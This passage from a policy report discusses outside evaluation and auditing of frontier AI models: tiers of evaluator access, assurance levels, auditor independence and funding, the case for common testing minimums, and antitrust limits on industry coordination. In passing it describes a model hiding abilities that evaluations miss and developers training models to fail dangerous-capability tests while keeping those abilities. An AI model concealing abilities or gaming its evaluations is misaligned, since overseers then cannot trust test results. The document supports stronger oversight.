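| AL1 | Black-box access before release, including versions without safety training and with filters off; written reasoning | System prompt and tools; dual-use topics in the training data; statements about the company's tests; how well the filters work | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1, plus detailed test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
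| AL3 | AL2, plus full access to internal calculations and filters | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues derive AL1 partly from the Code's own text. After release, the Code requires companies to give some outside evaluators the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, together with its written reasoning. They argue that providing the same access before release would create similar costs and security risks, so companies probably have to provide it then too. For AL2, they point to access that companies have already given, such as fine-tuning and token probabilities from OpenAI. They found no outside evaluator who had received white-box access to a closed model, so they place such access beyond the state of the art.

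Evaluators could use these levels to dispute limits on their access. If a company refused to allow fine-tuning after a large jump in capability, the evaluator could say that the company had fallen below the state of the art and cite earlier cases. The company could reply that the mapping is only one group's interpretation. Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code leaves room for disagreement and that they relied on public information, which may not reflect the access companies give. AL2 also combines examples from different companies and years, much like the peer ceiling that SaferAI calculated for frameworks.

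The clearest gap between these levels and current practice is in how much time evaluators get. Even AL1 requires 20 business days, but Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had a week or less to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues took the 20-day minimum from the Code. It would be much shorter if "best practice" meant what companies normally do.

The vocabulary is not settled either. Charnock and colleagues class the model's written reasoning as black-box access, while an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* lists it under grey-box. The papers came out in the same month and share two authors, Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood. An evaluator with a contract for "grey-box access" could therefore get much less than they expected.

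### Keeping secrets on both sides

Giving evaluators more access creates a security risk. An evaluator who can study a model's filters may learn how to bypass them, and token probabilities can reveal details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, activity logs, on-site reading rooms and non-disclosure agreements. For much of the deeper testing, the weights can stay on the company's servers while the evaluator works through a controlled interface.

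Evaluators also have information to protect, mainly their test questions, which a developer could use to train its next model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' privacy especially poorly. A 2026 pilot addressed this problem. According to MINT Research, Google DeepMind staff wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" and expected this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK institute used secure hardware to protect both sides, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

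### What an evaluator could say about one claim

Suppose a company claims that its new model cannot help a novice build a biological weapon. The table shows what an evaluator could say in support of that claim at each level if every test went well. The statements are invented but follow the two papers' descriptions of the levels. The access levels concern tests of one model, while the assurance levels concern how far outsiders can rely on conclusions about the company.

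| Level | What the evaluator could say | Why the claim might still be false |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | "With safety training removed and filters off, we could not get useful help with the hardest steps in 20 business days." | Better prompts or fine-tuning might bring out the ability |
| AL2 | "Fine-tuning the model on biology data did not bring out the ability either." | The model might be hiding an ability that fine-tuning does not reveal |
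| AL3 | "We found no sign of hidden ability in its internal calculations, and the company's full test records support its conclusion." | Methods for reading those calculations are experimental, and the test tasks may be unrealistic |
| AAL-1 | "We saw no glaring faults in the evidence for this model, assuming that the company told us the truth." | The company might have left out a bad result |
| AAL-2 | "We reproduced the main biology tests and confirmed that the model we tested is the one on sale." | An internal model that we did not examine might give more help |
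| AAL-3 | "We have access to all the company's models, and none gave this help in our tests." | The company might have tampered with our monitoring |
| AAL-4 | "We would say the same even if the company had tried hard to deceive us." | Our tests might be poor measures of what a novice needs |

Tests establish only a lower bound on a model's abilities, so no evaluator in the table says that the model "cannot" help. Deeper access makes a low score more convincing because it lets evaluators rule out explanations other than a lack of ability.

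The evaluator also needs someone to define the claim. "Novice" might mean someone with or without a biology degree, and "help" might mean any improvement over a search engine or a doubling of the success rate. Even if an AAL-4 audit established with great confidence that the model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, the company and its critics could still disagree about whether that increase was acceptable.

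### When companies consider outside assessment suitable

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes leading developers' practices. It presents outside assessment as a complement to a company's own safety work, to be used "where appropriate", and assigns it three functions.

The first is confirmation, in which outsiders check the company's work. For the weapons claim, they might rerun the tests, ask whether the laboratory questions cover the steps that stop novices, or examine the reasoning from the scores to the release decision. METR's review of Anthropic's section on automated research, described earlier, resembled the last of these.

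In the second function, robustness, outsiders test the claim with their own methods, including attempts to break the safeguards. In the third, supplementation, a company brings in experts or extra staff for its own tests, such as biologists who design a new task. A company that reported only supplementation could truthfully say that outside experts had been involved, although nobody outside had checked its conclusion.

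The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly valuable when a model is near or past a capability threshold, when the safeguards are new, or when a subject is so specialised or secret that the company lacks the knowledge. For models far from a threshold, limited confirmation may be enough. This is a sensible way to use a small number of experts, but the company's own tests determine whether a model seems far from the threshold, and poor elicitation would make it seem further away. The models that most need an outside check could therefore receive only limited confirmation. Charnock and colleagues' access levels have a similar weakness, because someone must judge that a model poses low risk before deciding that AL1 is enough. A trigger that outsiders could verify, such as the computing power used in training, would avoid some of this circularity.

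The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' association, also disagrees with the audit researchers about how much evaluators should see. It would give assessors "only the minimum information necessary", which limits leaks, but assessors may not know what they need until they have looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* ties access to the level of assurance, and recommends that auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification. If the company in the weapons example would not provide a version without safety training, the auditor could treat the refusal as a reason to doubt the claim.

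The proposals also differ on how independent auditors must be. The Frontier Model Forum allows sufficiently independent employees to carry out some robustness assessments. Brundage and colleagues think a company's internal auditors are not independent enough to provide credible assurance, and aviation offers some support for this view. The US regulator let Boeing itself certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX, which was later involved in two crashes that killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of respondents reported "undue pressure" from management.

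### Who checks and pays the auditors

The White House accord calls for independent auditors or evaluators without saying who qualifies. Desai (2026), in the Fortune opinion article *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap because two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. The article discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter requirements. Her examples are still persuasive. A firm that helped design a company's controls should not judge them, and customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a general endorsement.

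Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent reviews of auditors' work. She also argues that audit teams need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine governance and evidence. Few firms are likely to have both.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes much the same safeguards in more detail, and several of its contributors also work for organisations that could carry out the audits. It adds waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit. It also recommends that auditors avoid depending on one client. Other professions have capped a single client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, which would be hard to meet in such a small industry.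 An auditor that earned equal fees from the accord's six signatories and had no other clients would receive about 17% of its fees from each.

An auditor whose fee does not depend on the result still hopes for more work. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues list alternatives in which the money would come from insurers, a regulator, business customers or an industry levy. They think funding by insurers and regulators deserves particular attention, and point out that insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. That incentive is weaker for a catastrophe, because an insurer's loss is limited to the amount it has insured. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work, but they wanted progress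 by the end of 2026.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would gather the founding members and provide the initial money. An AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, so six companies paying $1 million each per year could fund one annual audit apiece. Pooling the money would make auditors less dependent on any single developer. However, if each company could still choose its own auditor, the auditor would still have an incentive to please it, and if the companies ran the fund together, they could favour lenient auditors. The fund would therefore need managers from outside the industry to assign the auditors.

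Someone also has to decide who is competent to audit, as California will for the auditors it designates. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests an accreditation programme with a basic certificate and specialist ones, for example in biosecurity. Academics could take the programme, which would enlarge the pool of auditors. Evaluators have also formed the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, SecureBio and AVERI. The forum promised a new standard for independent evaluations on its launch page. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that independent watchdogs check whether assessments meet this standard, AEF-1.

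Even a qualified auditor may turn down the riskiest work. A developer could sue over a critical report that lowered its share price, and most auditors have far less money than the companies they examine. Researchers who test public models without permission also risk losing their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that experts at a Stanford-MIT-Princeton workshop called for legal protection for evaluators. Brundage and colleagues support protection only for people who test in good faith and follow established practices. They warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for harm.

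For supervision, they propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron's collapse. It would be a non-profit that could inspect audits, fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. A government would approve its standards, and many of its board members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The body could test an audit's quality by giving a second auditor the same access and comparing their conclusions. If one auditor approved Birch's release and the other objected, the body would have to decide whether one of them had made a mistake or the criteria were too vague.

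## The dispute over fixing a minimum now

The dispute is about whether anyone knows enough yet to write a good common minimum for frameworks and evaluations, who should write it, and whether competing companies may legally agree on one. Few people who work on frontier AI argue that frameworks and evaluations should never have to meet a common minimum. In September 2026, OpenAI promised to work with other developers on voluntary standards, "with or without government support".

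### Is the science too young?

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), Britain's AISI judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify that a model was safe. AISI had been testing models for about a year and said it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out anything close to what a determined attacker could get from a model.

Two years later AISI was still cautious. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it wrote that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. It planned to help establish best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards", but was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

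The worry is that an official standard would preserve a weak method. In 2024 AISI described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, and a worrying result leads to one or two weeks of work by specialists. If their findings are also worrying, a third tier can take several weeks and include trials with human volunteers. AISI considered it an open question how well results from one tier predict those from the next. If a regulator wrote this scheme into a rule and the automated tests missed three dangerous models in ten, companies could release the missed models and truthfully say that they had followed the rule.

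The best reply is that a minimum could forbid practices that nearly everyone considers wrong, without having to certify safety. The field agrees more about errors than about methods. The Frontier Model Forum lists flaws that outside reviewers look for in a company's safety argument, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, or dismissing results that contradict the conclusion. AISI and the international network both warn against tuning prompts on the final test tasks, and a rule against this is unlikely to go out of date.

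Waiting also slows the science. The Forum acknowledges that the lack of technical standards leads assessors to design their studies inconsistently and makes results hard to compare. Researchers then have less evidence about which methods work.

This reply holds for test quality but not for the score at which a model counts as dangerous. Choosing that score requires knowing how test results relate to real harm, and AISI wrote that evaluators cannot establish this without detailed models of how the harm would occur.

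### Can a standard keep up?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act too early, they may entrench ineffective rules, and if they wait, they may leave society exposed to serious risks. Europe's experience supports the concern about acting too early, since its standards bodies took more than three years to finish one of the ten AI standards the European Commission had requested.

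A minimum can adapt if it specifies a purpose rather than a number. For example, a rule that testers must spend as much on each attack as a real attacker could afford stays useful as computing gets cheaper. If a number is unavoidable, the standard could give it an expiry date. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman made a related proposal around the start of December 2026, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They suggested limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, with the industry adjusting those limits as its confidence in safety techniques improved.

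How well an adjustable limit works depends heavily on who adjusts it, because a body that can tighten a limit within a month can loosen it just as quickly. Companies have loosened their own frameworks in this way.

### Training to the test, and tests too dangerous to publish

As the Canadian institute warned, a fixed test encourages developers to train for it. Doing so raises the score on an ordinary benchmark, but a company usually wants a low score on a test for dangerous abilities. It might therefore train its model to refuse or fail tasks that resemble the official ones, while the model remains capable of similar attacks elsewhere.

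The remedy is to keep the method fixed and keep changing the tasks. Suppose a model retrieves files from 10 of 50 published practice networks and from 24 of 50 new ones of the same difficulty. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in a thousand, so the regulator would have good reason to suspect that training had affected the result on the published networks. But someone has to pay for new tasks every year, and outsiders can't check the quality of tasks they never see.

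A related objection is the need for secrecy. AISI wrote that modelling a risk in detail often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific paths to harm. The Frontier Model Forum says outsiders may be unable to reproduce a test exactly if disclosing its techniques would reveal sensitive information or a company's intellectual property.

These are good reasons to withhold some test material, but not to go without a minimum. A list of the steps at which novices fail to make a virus could help a novice make one, but most of what a minimum would have to settle is harmless to publish, including sample sizes, the scoring of cheating and the burden of proof. For example, publishing a rule that a trial must have an 80% chance of detecting a worrying effect would not help a novice. A government institute could keep the dangerous tasks secret and publish the rules for using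 them. Commercial secrecy deserves less weight, because the company benefits from it.

### The cost of having no minimum

Companies already base release decisions on these tests, whether or not the science is ready, and they know the tests have gaps. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic warned, in a paper published on 13 November 2026, that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real conversations. An opponent of early standards could answer that official approval would make a poor test more dangerous, because people would trust it more. That is a strong objection to a certificate of safety, but a weaker one to a rule that only stops companies from citing tests that fall below the minimum.

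Without a common minimum, companies also set their own standards and judge whether they meet them. Ayobami (2025) points out in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that a council within Google DeepMind reviews whether the company is following its own framework. Google also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite committing to report its models' capabilities and limitations. The Frontier Model Forum defends self-assessment by arguing that internal teams know their systems best. That is a good reason to let companies run tests, but it does not explain why they should also decide what counts as passing.

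Ayobami's most persuasive argument is that two companies could test similar models and reach opposite verdicts. As he reads Meta's framework, a model must have every ability needed for an attack before Meta has to add safeguards, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic might act when only some are present. If an attack needs five abilities and a model has four, Meta could release the model without adding safeguards while another company held back a similar one, and both would have followed their own policies.

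He proposes that regulators define each risk level with examples of what a model can do. A model would belong to a level if it could do any of the tasks listed there, or another of equal complexity or consequence. For example, a model would reach the third of his four levels of autonomy if it let a research team advance AI more than twice as fast as teams without it. The company would need adequate safeguards before releasing a model at the third level. If it expected a model to reach the fourth level before the next round of tests, it would have to stop development until it had adequate safeguards. These definitions are clearer than Meta's phrase "significant uplift", but people could still dispute whether two tasks are equally complex. Anthropic has also found a similar doubling test hard to apply.

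A mistake in a common threshold would affect every company at once, but different thresholds provide little protection. A strict company's verdict does not bind the others, so the public is exposed to whatever the most lenient company releases.

State laws make the dispute somewhat more urgent. Three American states require developers to explain how they incorporate standards, and Illinois will require auditors to follow "generally accepted" ones. OpenAI supports all three laws partly because it thinks they can help establish harmonised standards. Singer and colleagues, like the California legislature, see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies, but evidence is hard to combine when every company measures differently.

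Courts may also rule before a standard exists. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a case like this depends on whether a developer was careful enough, the court will have to decide for itself how much care is enough.

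### Lessons from banks and cars

OpenAI has compared shared safety standards to building codes and fire standards, which society developed by learning from many fires. Bank stress tests are a closer comparison, because they concern rare disasters and rely on disputed forecasts.

Ayobami explains that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed their own scenarios to test whether they could survive a downturn. After Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, the Federal Reserve gave them three common scenarios: baseline, adverse and severely adverse. Banks could still use their own models to calculate how each scenario would affect them.

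A hypothetical bank has capital worth 10% of its assets and must keep at least 4.5%. It would have 7% left after a mild recession of its own choosing, and pass, but only 4% left after the regulator's severe recession, and fail. The bank's finances and forecasting model are the same in both tests, and the standard only prevents it from choosing an easy scenario.

The Federal Reserve did this without waiting for economists to agree on how to forecast a recession. A regulator could do something similar for frontier AI by specifying the attacker, the attacker's budget and the target, and letting each developer use its own harness.

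The comparison with banks fails in two respects. Banks have records of losses from many past recessions, whereas nobody has data on catastrophes caused by frontier AI. Capital also absorbs losses from any cause, so a bank that prepares for a fall in house prices is partly protected against other shocks, but a filter that blocks questions about viruses does nothing to stop a cyberattack.

Car safety offers evidence that early standards can be useful and still change later. Euro NCAP, an independent programme, has published crash-test ratings since 1997. Manufacturers first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to get the top rating, but a Volvo got it about five months later. Euro NCAP has since revised its tests repeatedly and warns buyers not to compare ratings from different periods.

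But crash testers have advantages that AI evaluators lack. They can compare their results with records of real accidents, and a car does not normally behave differently because it is being tested. Drivers also want to survive a crash, so a good rating sells cars. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, so a voluntary rating would put less commercial pressure on the developer.

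Both histories suggest that a minimum for test methods can be set before the science is settled, if someone has the authority to revise the minimum. They give less support to setting a limit for a kind of harm that nobody has yet observed.

### Who should write it?

AI developers know the most about their models, and Ayobami, who wants binding rules, accepts that they are better placed than regulators to evaluate them. But developers also have an interest in the result. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards on how to measure capabilities, how people should oversee automated AI research, and how to report incidents using common severity levels. These standards would not automatically lead to licensing or mandatory review before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards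 For Frontier AI*, so a developer could fail to meet them and still release its model.

Altman and Brockman's later proposal is stricter because developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argue that common standards would keep careful developers from losing out to careless ones. They suggest measuring capability with perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

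Perplexity shows why a company's preferred test needs outside scrutiny, because the score depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 125. If the first has a perplexity of 8, the second has a perplexity of about 5.3 (8^(100/125)) and looks more capable. A standard could correct for this by measuring prediction per character. The people setting it would still have to establish what perplexity makes a model dangerous, and a model's skill at predicting ordinary text may reveal little about whether it can help with a weapon.

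Governments can make a standard binding, and their institutes can use secret intelligence about real threats. But they often see only what developers agree to show them. Ayobami would give an independent public body the legal power to demand reports and audits. The EU's AI Office already has some such powers, while AISI has chosen to contribute expertise rather than issue rules.

Evaluators know how to test models and do not sell models themselves, but they depend on developers for access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them "deep access", including to unfinished models, source code and training data as needed. Most evaluators have had far less. Even so, OpenAI chose the four organisations, and ITPro reports that the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish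 findings. An evaluator that helped to write a very strict standard might worry that developers would not invite it back. It could also be biased towards strictness, since a standard that requires more outside testing creates more work for evaluators.

Expert authors with no ties to any of these groups would be hard to find. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves show how small the field is, but they do not discredit the report.

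The bank example suggests a way to divide the work. Companies and evaluators, who have the technical knowledge, could propose test methods. A public body could choose among them and set the limit, because how much risk other people must bear is not a technical question.

### May competitors agree on a standard?

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development, according to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes the request as covering joint development of safety standards. The legal risk depends on which of these two activities the companies undertake.

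| What competitors might agree on | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Sharing technical details of a threat, such as a new way to bypass safeguards | Low |
| Using a common method to run and report tests | Probably low, if each company still makes its own release decisions |
| Withholding any model that passes a common threshold | Uncertain, because the agreement restricts what each company can sell |
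| Slowing development together | High |

For the first row, Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the American antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. The statement does not settle how they would treat agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. For the last row, Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that regulators or courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing legal protections only partly cover it.

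Officials have shown little enthusiasm for a waiver. Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, so no exemption is needed. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, also thought the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed no waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request a ruse.

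The concern about moats is reasonable, because a standard can exclude smaller competitors even if its drafters mean well. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion, but 5% for one with $100 million. Applying the standard only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as the main duties in the state laws do, would keep that cost below 1% of revenue.

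The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the anonymous views of competition experts on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. A third thought that a standards organisation could address safety within existing law.

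Congress has considered a narrower exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed letting AI companies share information about threats such as cyberattacks and loss of control. A Bloomberg report relayed by Asianet Newsable said the proposal had gone into the annual defence bill. As described, it would help companies warn one another but would not authorise them to agree on a minimum.

Competition law therefore does little to explain why there is no common testing method, since companies could probably develop one through an open standards body. It is a more serious obstacle to a private agreement between competitors on when to withhold a model. A government could largely remove that obstacle by setting the threshold itself, because companies that follow a public rule don't need an agreement with each other.
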